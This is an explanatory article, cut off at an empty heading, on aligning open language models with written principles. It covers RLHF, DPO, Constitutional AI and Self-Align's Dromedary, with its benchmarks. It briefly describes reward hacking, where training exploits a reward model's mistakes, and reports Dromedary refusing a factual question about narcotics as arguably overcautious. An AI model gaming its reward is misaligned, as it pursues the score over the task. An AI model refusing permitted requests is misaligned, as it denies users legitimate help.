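# Aligning open language models from written principles with little human data

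## What it means to align a model from written principles

Aligning a language model from written principles means using a short list of rules as the main human input when training it to behave as an assistant. These rules, called principles, might require the assistant to discourage illegal activity, for instance, or to admit when its knowledge is out of date. In the more usual approach, people write sample answers and compare many thousands of machine-written ones. In principle-based methods, a language model does most of this work, using the rules to produce or judge the training data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the best-known early method in December 2022. Since 2023, academic groups and developers of open models (models whose trained weights outsiders can obtain and modify) have tried to do without the human data that Anthropic's method still used.

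### From text predictor to assistant

All of these methods start from a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. When given a request, it writes a likely continuation, which is often not an answer. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example to Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*. If someone asks GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it may well write more requests of the same sort, about climate change or the big bang, which would be a reasonable guess at what comes next on a random web page. OpenAI's retrained version, InstructGPT, answered the request with a reply that begins "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw", as printed in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022).

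The model had most of the knowledge in that reply before the retraining. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reported that the retraining used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, the original text-prediction phase, and described the process as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. Alignment from principles relies on the same idea. If a base model can already explain the moon landing to a child and tell a good explanation from a bad one, a few rules might be enough to make it give the good one.

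The easiest approach is to change only the prompt. A user can put a few requests with good answers ahead of the moon question, and the model will tend to continue the pattern. Researchers call this in-context learning, and each worked example in the prompt is an exemplar. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, used as many exemplars as would fit, typically 10 to 100, and found that larger models gained more from them. Exemplars help only to a degree, though. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had human labelers compare outputs. The labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a well-chosen prompt with exemplars.

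Exemplars also take up room in every prompt. Context distillation avoids this. The model writes responses with the long prompt in place, then developers delete the prompt and train the model on only the questions and responses, so it learns to behave as if the prompt were still there.

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, trains a model on questions paired with desired responses. In the classic version, people write these responses, which are called demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts, then fine-tuned GPT-3 to reproduce them.

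Choosing between two answers is often easier than writing one. Suppose the fine-tuned model produces two replies to the moon prompt, one about astronauts riding a big rocket and one about orbital rendezvous, and a labeler picks the first. The prompt, the two replies and the label make up a preference pair. To collect pairs faster, the InstructGPT labelers ranked between four and nine replies at a time on about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs. The labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so even careful human labels are fairly noisy.

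### Turning preferences into training

A reward model converts these choices into a score. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the other one and $r(x,y)$ for the score. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise choice, puts the probability that a labeler prefers $y_w$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training the reward model means minimising

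$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Training makes the labels as probable as possible over all the pairs by scoring the preferred response above the other. The loss for each pair depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the two moon replies get equal scores, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A two-point lead for the rocket reply cuts the loss to 0.13, and a two-point lead for the orbital one raises it to 2.13.

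The formula is the same whether the label comes from a contractor or from a language model with a principle in its prompt. Most of the methods in this field use this fact.

With a reward model in hand, developers train the assistant to score well on it. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF, or RLAIF when an AI supplied the preference labels. The goal has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

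Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, normally the SFT model. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from the copy by averaging $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses from $\pi$. $\beta$ sets how strongly this drift is penalized. The model should therefore earn high scores while still writing much as it did before.

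Training penalises drift from the old model because the reward model learned from that model's responses, and its scores are reliable only for similar text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the model within that range and stops it from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer. Without the penalty, training tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. For example, if the scores happen to favour a cheerful tone, the moon reply may end up cheerful but say nothing about the moon.

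The usual algorithm for this is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model samples responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the model in small steps to make high-scoring responses more likely. PPO works, but it is laborious because training has to generate text continually and run four networks: the model itself, the frozen copy, the reward model and a network that estimates expected reward.

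Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimization or DPO. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best model is the old one reweighted by reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and computing it takes too much computation to be practical. But the equation can be rearranged so that the reward equals $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so that term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. This leaves the same loss as before, with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of the score. Developers can minimise it directly on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. In experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters,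 DPO matched or beat PPO at summarisation and single-turn dialogue. DPO made preference training much easier for small groups to run, but it needs labelled preference pairs as much as PPO does.

### Constitutional AI and its starting point

Anthropic's method replaced some of those labels with rules. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave an assistant prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the assistant named an app. The researchers then prompted it to point out what was harmful in its answer and to rewrite it, and the rewritten version advised against the hacking. They had the assistant revise each answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16, and fine-tuned a base model on the results. In a second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful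 prompt, and a language model picked the less harmful one according to another randomly drawn principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these AI labels and then applied reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. Crowdworkers judged the final model less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels. Part of that margin may come from the test, in which the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer answers that engaged with the question, whereas the older human labels had favoured evasive ones.

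Bai and colleagues' method removed human labels for harm but kept them for helpfulness. The assistant that wrote and revised the first answers had already been trained with RLHF on human helpfulness judgments. For the fine-tuning stage, it also wrote ordinary helpful answers to 135,296 human-written prompts. The reward model then learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness. The statement in the paper's abstract that the only human oversight is a list of principles is therefore true only for harmlessness.

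The later open methods set out to remove this dependence. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, argued that earlier RLAIF work relied heavily on human preferences because of its RLHF warm-up, and asked whether AI feedback could replace human feedback from scratch. Self-critique may not strictly require such a warm-up, since Bai and colleagues describe their starting point more loosely, as any model trained to follow instructions. The distinction hardly mattered for a university group at the start of 2023, because it was unlikely to have a strong model of either kind.

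### Spring 2023

From February 2023, such a group could get a good base model. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) presented four, with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter version beat the far larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Training the largest took about 21 days on 2,048 high-end graphics processors, which is well beyond a university budget. According to Meta AI's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), researchers could apply for the weights case by case, under a noncommercial licence.

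Human labels were the next obstacle. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes hiring labelers as too costly for most researchers, but the cost depends heavily on scale. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulated human preferences with OpenAI models for $6 per thousand, about 50 times cheaper than crowdworkers, which puts the human price near $300 per thousand. At that rate, ten thousand pairs would cost around $3,000, which a university lab can afford. For comparing summaries, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gives a higher estimate of $0.67 per human label, against $0.06 per GPT-4 label, excluding the cost of training annotators. Meta's 2023 assistant, LLaMA-2-Chat, used more than 1.4 million human preference labels, according to the SALMON paper. At $0.67 each, those would cost about $950,000.

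AI labels were cheap and not obviously worse than human ones. In the AlpacaFarm tests, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (66%). But GPT-4 had itself been trained with extensive human feedback, and it belonged to OpenAI.

Most open projects that spring went further and copied the answers as well. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 instructions and responses, which they generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for under $500. Two weeks later LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) did something similar with about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Distillation means training one model on the outputs or judgments of another, usually stronger model, called the teacher. OpenAI's terms of use forbade using its outputs to develop competing models. Sun, Shen and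 colleagues (2023) raised a more basic objection in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, which introduced Self-Align, their method for training a base model on its own rule-guided answers. They objected that a distilled model still depends indirectly on all the human labour that went into its teacher.

### Four things a method might do without

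"Little human data" can therefore mean several things. A method may avoid demonstrations (responses written by people), preference labels, or a stronger teacher model. It may also avoid human-written prompts, which are easy to overlook because they contain no answers. A method that avoids one of these often relies more on another, as when a lab replaces its labelers with GPT-4. The four systems described so far compare as follows.

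| System | Demonstrations | Human preference labels | Prompts | Stronger teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts | Rankings on about 33,000 prompts | From customers and contractors, including 31,000 for reinforcement learning alone | None |
| Constitutional AI | A few exemplars in prompts | 135,296 for helpfulness, none for harmlessness | 42,496 human-written harmful prompts and 135,296 helpful ones, plus many model-written | None |
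| Alpaca | 175 seed examples | None of its own | 52,000, generated from the seeds by the teacher | text-davinci-003 |
| Vicuna | None of its own | None of its own | From ChatGPT users, in about 70,000 conversations | ChatGPT |

The principles are also human input, and a few lines of text can take much more work than their length suggests. Bai and colleagues chose theirs in what they call a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way", which means people looked at outputs and rewrote the principles.

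Published counts of human supervision differ in what they include. The Self-Align total of fewer than 300 lines includes 195 seed prompts as well as the principles and exemplars. The comparison table in the SALMON paper lists 6 demonstrations and 0 preference labels for SALMON but has no column for prompts, even though training used whole datasets of them. Hidden supervision is human or teacher-model input that a method uses but leaves out of its headline count.

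## How Self-Align turns sixteen principles into training data

Self-Align turns LLaMA-65B, the largest of Meta's first LLaMA models, into an assistant called Dromedary. Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab developed the method. The *Dromedary Model Card* dates the training to April and May 2023. The method has four stages. First, the base model makes up a few hundred thousand requests. Second, it answers them with sixteen principles in its prompt. Third, the researchers delete the principles and train a fresh copy of the base model on the requests and answers alone. Fourth, this trained copy writes longer answers, and the researchers train another fresh copy on those.

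LLaMA-65B, either as the base model or after fine-tuning, writes nearly all the text in this pipeline. No stronger model answers the requests, so any improvement must come from the prompts or from discarding bad answers. The training stages then teach the model to give similar answers without the prompts.

### Making up the requests

Sun and colleagues generated prompts with Self-Instruct, a 2022 method in which a model repeatedly extends a list of tasks, starting from 175 written by hand. In each round, the model writes similar tasks, a filter discards the poor and repetitive ones, and the rest join the list for the next round. LLaMA-65B produced 267,597 prompts this way.

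The researchers also listed 20 types of question that a model with fixed knowledge can't answer or is likely to get wrong, each with a sample topic and question. Some need real-time information ("what is the weather like in New York?"), some need knowledge of the future (the winner of the 2028 presidential election), and one type concerns random private people. Prompted with a question type, the base model generated ten topics for it, each a noun phrase of up to three words. After removing duplicates, the researchers gave the model 20 pairs of topic and type at a time as hints, and it wrote 20 new instructions. This added 99,121 prompts, for a total of 366,718.

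They called this step topic-guided red-teaming, which is slightly misleading. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its faults, and with chatbots it usually means trying to get the model to say something harmful. None of the 20 seed questions does that. The closest asks about the right thing to do after seeing someone steal from a store. Most of the questions test whether the model will make up an answer when it lacks the information.

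### Answering with the rules in view

In the second stage the base model reads one long prompt, made up of the sixteen principles, five exemplars and, at the very end, a new request. The researchers brainstormed the principles themselves, borrowing from Constitutional AI, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and research on prompting. In brief:

| No. | Principle | What it tells the assistant |
|---|---|---|
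| 1 | Ethical | Steer users away from illegal, immoral or harmful topics |
| 2 | Informative | Give accurate, relevant and up-to-date information |
| 3 | Helpful | Be positive, interesting, helpful and engaging |
| 4 | Question assessment | First check that the question is valid and ethical |
| 5 | Reasoning | Reason rigorously and defensibly |
| 6 | Multi-aspect | Add details to cover several aspects in depth |
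| 7 | Candor | Admit not knowing |
| 8 | Knowledge recitation | For topics with, say, a Wikipedia entry, recite related passages |
| 9 | Static | You cannot provide real-time information |
| 10 | Clarification | Ask for details if the request is ambiguous |
| 11 | Numerical sensitivity | Take care with numbers in the request |
| 12 | Dated knowledge | Your knowledge ends in 2021 and may be wrong |
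| 13 | Step-by-step | Give the justification before the answer |
| 14 | Balanced perspectives | On controversial topics, present both sides |
| 15 | Creative | You can write poems, stories, code, songs and so on |
| 16 | Operational | Attempt any task that a computer could carry out |

Only the first and fourth of Self-Align's principles concern harm, whereas all sixteen of Bai and colleagues' revision principles target harmlessness. Self-Align's principles 9, 12 and 15 are more facts about the assistant than rules of conduct. A base model has to be given these facts because it has never been an assistant.

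The exemplars show how to apply the rules. In one, a user asks who is president of the US in 2025. Before replying, the assistant writes "internal thoughts" noting that the question is about 2025, that its knowledge ends in 2021, and that it should therefore follow rules 3 (helpful), 7 (candor) and 12 (dated knowledge). It then replies that it can't predict the president in 2025, that Joe Biden held the office when its knowledge ended, and that the user should check a current source. The other exemplars deal with the identity of Zhiqing Sun (the paper's first author), a list of numbers to sort, the weather, and the alpaca's family.

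In one of the paper's worked examples, the new request at the end of the prompt is for the names of the characters in the 2023 season of *Stranger Things*. LLaMA-65B continues the pattern by writing internal thoughts, in which it classifies the 2023 season as a future event and picks rule 12. It then writes a reply explaining that its knowledge stops in September 2021, that it can't predict future events, and that the user should look up the latest information. It copies much of the wording from the 2025 exemplar.

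The model can copy the exemplars very literally. The weather exemplar recommends checking a forecast "or by watching the news", which is not quite grammatical. When asked for directions from a hotel to a mall, the model recommended checking a map "or by asking a local resident". The exemplars therefore not only illustrate the principles but also set the tone, layout, stock phrases and even grammar slips of the training data.

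Still, the model can apply a rule that its examples don't demonstrate. The five exemplars cite all sixteen rules except 1, 4 and 14, so none of them shows a refusal of a harmful request. Yet when asked about the most lethal narcotic, the model cited rule 1 and declined, which was arguably too strict for a factual question. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had noticed something similar in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They gave models a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. None showed a refusal of a dangerous request, but the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. A base model learns a great deal from its training text about how such an assistant would behave, and the prompt seems to bring out that knowledge.

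Askell and colleagues also worried that prompting would only make a model appear honest about its own abilities. That concern applies here. For example, the model gives the September 2021 date because the prompt contains it, not because of an assessment of its own knowledge.

Nothing in this stage checks whether the reply obeys the rules the model has just picked. When asked for something positive it had experienced that day, the model cited rule 4 (question assessment), explained that it was a static language model without sensors, and then said it had "helped many people today". The researchers included this reply among their selected examples. Still, they did filter out low-quality responses, which left 191,628 pairs from ordinary Self-Instruct and 67,250 from the topic-guided batch, for a total of 258,878, or about 71% of the requests.

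The model relied heavily on the rules for reasoning, step-by-step justification and creativity when it answered the ordinary prompts, and made more use of the rules for knowledge recitation and balanced perspectives on the topic-guided ones.

### Training the prompt away

For each surviving pair, the researchers now deleted the principles, the exemplars and the internal thoughts. All that remains of the *Stranger Things* example is the request and the reply about September 2021. They fine-tuned the original base model on these pairs and called the step principle engraving. They also added a modified version of 910 short pairs from the Vicuna project, which taught the model to give its name as Dromedary. (In the second stage the assistant had gone by Watson, because that name takes up less of the prompt.)

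During this training, the model's input left out all sixteen rules but kept a short introduction that named the assistant, described it as helpful, ethical and reliable, and included a sample self-introduction.

It may seem strange that a model can learn anything from its own answers. It can because the model that writes the answers and the model that learns from them read different things. In the notation of Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, let $x$ be a request from the set $\mathcal{D}$. A teacher template $T_{\text{teacher}}$ wraps it in the long prompt, and a student template $T_{\text{student}}$ wraps it in the short one. The frozen base model $P_0$ writes a completion $y$, and a function $f$ cuts out the reasoning and keeps the final answer. Training then adjusts the student $P_\theta$ to maximise

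$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_0(\cdot\mid T_{\text{teacher}}(x))}\Big[\log P_\theta\big(f(y)\mid T_{\text{student}}(x)\big)\Big]$$

The teacher and student start as the same network, so the student would have nothing to learn if the two templates were also the same and $f$ removed nothing. The whole training signal comes from the difference between what the model writes with the rules in its prompt and what it would write without them, which makes this context distillation. Sun and colleagues use that term only for their fourth stage, but engraving has the same structure, with $f$ deleting the internal thoughts.

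Context distillation trains a model on how it behaves after reading the principles, which is different from fine-tuning it on their text. Askell and colleagues, who introduced the method, explained the difference with a prompt that contains the numbers from 1 to 63. Given that prompt, a model will predict 64 next. Fine-tuning the model on the list instead makes it more likely to write lists of numbers, but it won't start its next text with 64. By the same logic, fine-tuning LLaMA on the sixteen principles would mostly teach it to write lists of principles.

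How much of the prompt's effect survives? In early tests, most but not all. Askell and colleagues found that distilled models did about as well as prompted ones on many evaluations, though contractors preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time. Snell and colleagues gave a model the instructions for ten language tasks and scored its outputs by their overlap with reference answers. The prompted teacher scored 43.4. The student, which saw no instructions, went from 9.0 before distillation to 34.7 after it, and used 11.1 times fewer tokens. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which language models read and write.)

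On alignment benchmarks, Self-Align's engraved model beat the base model with the full prompt. Sun and colleagues attribute this to training the model directly to give helpful and ethical answers, which may carry over to new questions better than a prompt does. The filter may also have helped, because the engraved model learned from only the better 71% of the answers, whereas the prompted model's answers are unfiltered.

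Later evidence suggests that it is not a fluke when a model performs better after distilling a prompt than when reading it. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) distilled medical and safety prompts into several small open models. Ordinary context distillation beat leaving the prompt in place in all six reported model-task pairings. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 68.4% without the medical prompt, 72.2% with it, and 75.2% after distillation. These were narrow tasks with right answers, and the models were already trained assistants, so the result supports the engraving step only indirectly.

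Ye and colleagues later criticised older versions of the technique, which would include Self-Align, for training the student on text the teacher wrote. In use, the student has to continue its own text, and it never learned to recover from its own mistakes. In their version, the student writes the answer without the prompt, and the teacher, which is given the prompt, rates each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. This raised the Llama-3.1-8B medical score to 76.7% and beat the older method in five of the six pairings.

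Putting the original prompt back into a model trained by this newer method can make it less accurate, a problem nobody had studied in 2023. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy fell in 8 of 14 configurations, and that models got questions wrong that they had just answered correctly without the prompt. The standard training only shapes what the model does without the prompt, so its behaviour with the prompt can drift. Adding a penalty for any difference between the two made these errors less common in 12 of the 14 configurations. Developers who train rules into a model and also leave them in its prompt as a precaution may therefore be making it worse. It is unknown whether this is true of Dromedary.

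The principles and exemplars took up about 1,800 of the 2,048 tokens LLaMA could handle at a time. Engraving removed the need to include them in the prompt, which left most of that space free for the conversation.

### Getting longer answers

In early testing, the engraved model's answers were too short, and it sometimes recited Wikipedia passages without addressing the question. The recitation looks like a side effect of principle 8. The short answers may be partly due to the second stage, where the researchers had to limit the internal thoughts and the reply to 256 tokens combined.

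Their remedy was a fourth stage, verbose cloning. They gave the engraved model a new prompt that described it as "Dromedary (extensive)", a version that writes long, detailed and well-organised answers. The model then answered the requests again with this prompt and without the sixteen rules. The *Stranger Things* request, for example, would now get a longer reply. The researchers trained the base model on the requests and the longer replies, leaving out the verbose prompt. The project's own notes, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Dromedary*, describe the released training set in the same way, with instructions written by the base model and responses written by the engraved model.

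This produced 358,777 answers, about 100,000 more than the engraved model was trained on, so the teacher must also have answered many requests whose first answers the filter had removed.

Both rounds of training started from the original LLaMA-65B and made one pass through the data. Both used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices, here in the attention layers. In the table, temperature sets how random the choice of each token is, and top-p limits the choice to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches the given value. The researchers used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.98 to generate requests, where variety matters most.

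| | Principle engraving | Verbose cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the answers | Base model, with principles and exemplars | Engraved model, with the verbose prompt |
| Temperature and top-p | 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Longest output | 256 tokens, thoughts included | 512 tokens |
| Training pairs | 258,878, plus 910 on its identity | 358,777 |
| Longest training text | 512 tokens | 768 tokens |
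| Training steps | About 335 | About 465 |
| Batch size | 768 | 768 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

The final Dromedary was trained only on answers from an intermediate model, which had been trained on the answers LLaMA wrote with the sixteen principles in view. The verbose prompt used to generate the intermediate model's answers contains a sample self-introduction that repeats four of the principles almost word for word, including the one about rigorous and defensible reasoning. The others, including candor and dated knowledge, reach Dromedary only through what the intermediate model learned. The longer answers also came with somewhat lower accuracy on multiple-choice tests.

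Later in 2023, the same group built Dromedary-2 on LLaMA-2 and found that adding one more exemplar, written in a fuller style, made the verbose cloning stage unnecessary.

### Choosing rules before answering or after

In Self-Align, the model picks the principles that apply before it answers, whereas Constitutional AI uses a randomly drawn principle to guide each critique and rewrite of an existing answer.

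Drawing principles at random makes sense for a list like Anthropic's, in which many principles were near-duplicates about harm in general. It would make less sense for the Self-Align list, whose rules are so varied that they need to be chosen to fit the task. Critiquing a poem for numerical sensitivity, for example, would waste effort. Having the model choose the rules also lets anyone checking the data see which ones it selected as relevant.

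Critique lets the model repair a finished answer. A critique of the reply about having helped many people that day might well have caught the contradiction. But critique takes more computation. With four rounds of critique and revision after the first answer, the model generates nine pieces of text per prompt, compared with one in Self-Align's second stage. It also requires more of the starting model, which has to follow an instruction to criticize its own work.

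It is unclear whether the written reasoning helps much in either method. When Bai and colleagues skipped the critique and went straight to the rewrite, small models gave less harmless answers, but large models showed no noticeable difference. They also found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and that varying the number of principles had no significant effect on harmlessness scores. Sun and colleagues left testing the effect of adding and removing principles for future work, so it is hard to tell which of the sixteen rules matter, or how much of the result comes from the exemplars instead.

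The clearest disadvantage of choosing principles first is that they must all fit in the context window, along with the exemplars, the request and the answer. With 1,800 of LLaMA's 2,048 tokens already in use, a seventeenth principle would have left less room for the answer. Constitutional AI has no such limit because it gives the model one principle at a time. Sun and colleagues counted at least 58 principles in use by Anthropic's Claude in 2023. Self-Align's sixteen principles take up about 300 words, so 58 of similar length would take up about 1,100, too many to fit alongside the exemplars.

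This limit has mostly gone away. Within months, LLaMA-2 doubled the context window to about 4,000 tokens, and in 2026 experiments Ye and colleagues distilled contexts of up to 16,384 tokens into models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. A developer repeating Self-Align today could use a rulebook many times as long, though the model would have to find the right rules in a much longer list.

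## What the Dromedary model achieved and where it fell short

In tests by Sun and colleagues in 2023, Dromedary answered more truthfully than plain LLaMA-65B and was much better at recognising harmless answers. In open-ended chat it beat Alpaca but lost to ChatGPT and Vicuna. It also beat GPT-4 on one benchmark, though that comparison is the weakest in the paper.

### Truthfulness

TruthfulQA, a benchmark from 2021, tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version, the model must pick the one true answer from a short list. Dromedary got 69% right, which Sun and colleagues reported as a record, above GPT-4's score.

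But Dromedary took the test in a modified form. The benchmark's creators explain in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the original scoring measures how probable the model finds the text of each answer, and counts the most probable one as its choice. Sun and colleagues instead gave the model one answer at a time. The prompt said that the user was in an exam and unsure whether the answer was true, and they compared the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the next word. For a question $q$ and candidate answers $a$, the two rules are roughly:

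$$\hat a_{\text{original}}=\arg\max_a\,\log P(a\mid q)\qquad\qquad \hat a_{\text{modified}}=\arg\max_a\,P(\text{“true”}\mid q,a)$$

The original and modified scoring rules can disagree. For example, if the question is what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, a model trained on web text may assign a high probability to "they get arthritis" and so fail under the original rule, even if it would answer "false" when asked directly. The modified rule may well be the better test of a model's knowledge. But Sun and colleagues took GPT-4's score from OpenAI's report and didn't run GPT-4 with their own prompt, so some of Dromedary's lead may come from the way the question was asked.

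Details of how a benchmark is run can greatly affect the results. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared several implementations of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The same models got widely different scores, and some changed places in the ranking. TruthfulQA's creators now recommend a version with only two choices, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, probably comes close to human performance.

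In the other version of TruthfulQA, the model writes its own answers, and specially trained models grade whether each answer is truthful and whether it is informative. A reply that admits ignorance counts as truthful but uninformative. The last column below is the difference between the first two.

| Model | Truthful | Truthful and informative | Truthful but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
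| Alpaca, rebuilt on LLaMA-65B | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Dromedary, engraved | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Dromedary, final | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.11 |

The final Dromedary scored 15 points higher than LLaMA on truthfulness, but 7 of those points came from uninformative answers. The engraved model, the version before verbose cloning, gained 17 points, 13 of them from uninformative answers. A model can gain a lot on this measure just by learning to say that it can't answer. Vicuna-13B did far better with a fifth of the parameters, and nearly all its truthful answers were informative.

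The comparison with Alpaca is fairer than most because Sun and colleagues rebuilt Alpaca on LLaMA-65B and trained it with LoRA, as they had Dromedary, so the two models differ mainly in their training data. The rebuilt Alpaca was trained on text-davinci-003's answers and ended up less truthful than its own base model. In this case, LLaMA's rule-guided answers were better training data for truthfulness than those of a stronger model. Vicuna's score suggests that using a different model's answers, or different conversations, could reverse that result.

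### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

The HHH (helpful, honest and harmless) evaluation has about 200 pairs of answers, roughly 50 in each of four categories, and the model has to choose the better answer in each pair. The better answer is always option A in the original data, so Sun and colleagues also tested the model with the positions swapped and combined the scores.

| Category | LLaMA-65B | Dromedary, engraved | Dromedary, final | Rebuilt Alpaca | ChatGPT |
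|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Helpful | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Honest | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Other | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Overall | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Nearly all of Dromedary's improvement over LLaMA is in harmlessness. The two-point gains in helpfulness and honesty each amount to about one question. An overall score of 0.83 on 200 questions has a margin of error of about five points, so the gap to ChatGPT is somewhat uncertain.

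The 20-point gain in harmlessness is still large, given that only two of the sixteen principles concern harm. The test prompt included a self-introduction in which the assistant promises to redirect harmful inquiries, and this alone could have raised the score. But Sun and colleagues say they gave LLaMA the same prompt as Dromedary, so training probably accounts for most of the difference. They didn't retrain the model without the two harm principles, so it is unclear whether those caused the gain.

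Writing a harmless answer is harder than choosing the less harmful of two, but Dromedary also did this in published samples. When asked how to get into someone else's online accounts, join a white supremacist group or steal from a grocery store, Alpaca gave advice each time, while Dromedary declined and listed reasons not to. In another sample, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book an Uber, and the question is which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. Dromedary and GPT-4 replied that this can't be determined, while ChatGPT, Vicuna and the other models each picked one of the two.

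The HHH results in the Dromedary paper do not include Vicuna. *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs* (2025) reported that Vicuna-13B scored 81% both overall and on harmlessness. Dromedary may therefore have been better than Vicuna at recognising harm, but it was five times as large, and the two papers may have used different prompts.

### Chat questions with GPT-4 as judge

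Sun and colleagues tested Dromedary's open-ended chat on the 80 questions LMSYS had compiled for Vicuna. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. It rated Dromedary above text-davinci-003 and Alpaca overall, but below ChatGPT and Vicuna.

The researchers helped Dromedary in this test by adding two worked examples from Vicuna's prompt to its own. One was a Python program with an explanation, and the other was a six-point comparison of renewable and non-renewable energy. This is somewhat at odds with the method's third stage, which is meant to remove exemplars from the prompt. Sun and colleagues also ran the test without the examples and found similar strengths and weaknesses across the question categories. They later reported that Dromedary-2 performed better than Dromedary without needing examples at test time.

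Dromedary beat both Alpaca and Vicuna in the categories that need more reasoning: mathematics, coding, counterfactual questions and Fermi problems, which ask for rough numerical estimates. For example, when asked for the value of $5x^3-2x+3$ at $x=2$, Dromedary correctly answered 39, whereas Vicuna squared the 2 instead of cubing it and got 19. Dromedary's larger base model is an obvious explanation for this advantage. Dromedary was weakest against ChatGPT and Vicuna on knowledge, roleplay, common sense and writing, where a good answer has to be well organised.

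The coding sample is less impressive. The task was to write a C++ program that reads a text file line by line and counts how often a specific word occurs. Dromedary's program reads the file word by word and counts occurrences of the word "specific".

GPT-4 may not have been a good judge of such answers. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), Vicuna's developers warned that AI judges can be poor at grading mathematics and reasoning, where Dromedary seemed strongest, and may favour longer answers, the first answer shown, and answers they wrote themselves. With some corrections, they found that GPT-4 agreed well with human preferences. But the breakdown by category is only suggestive, because 80 questions in nine categories average fewer than nine per category. Sun and colleagues left human evaluation for future work, so their ranking of chat quality depends entirely on GPT-4.

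### The verbose tax

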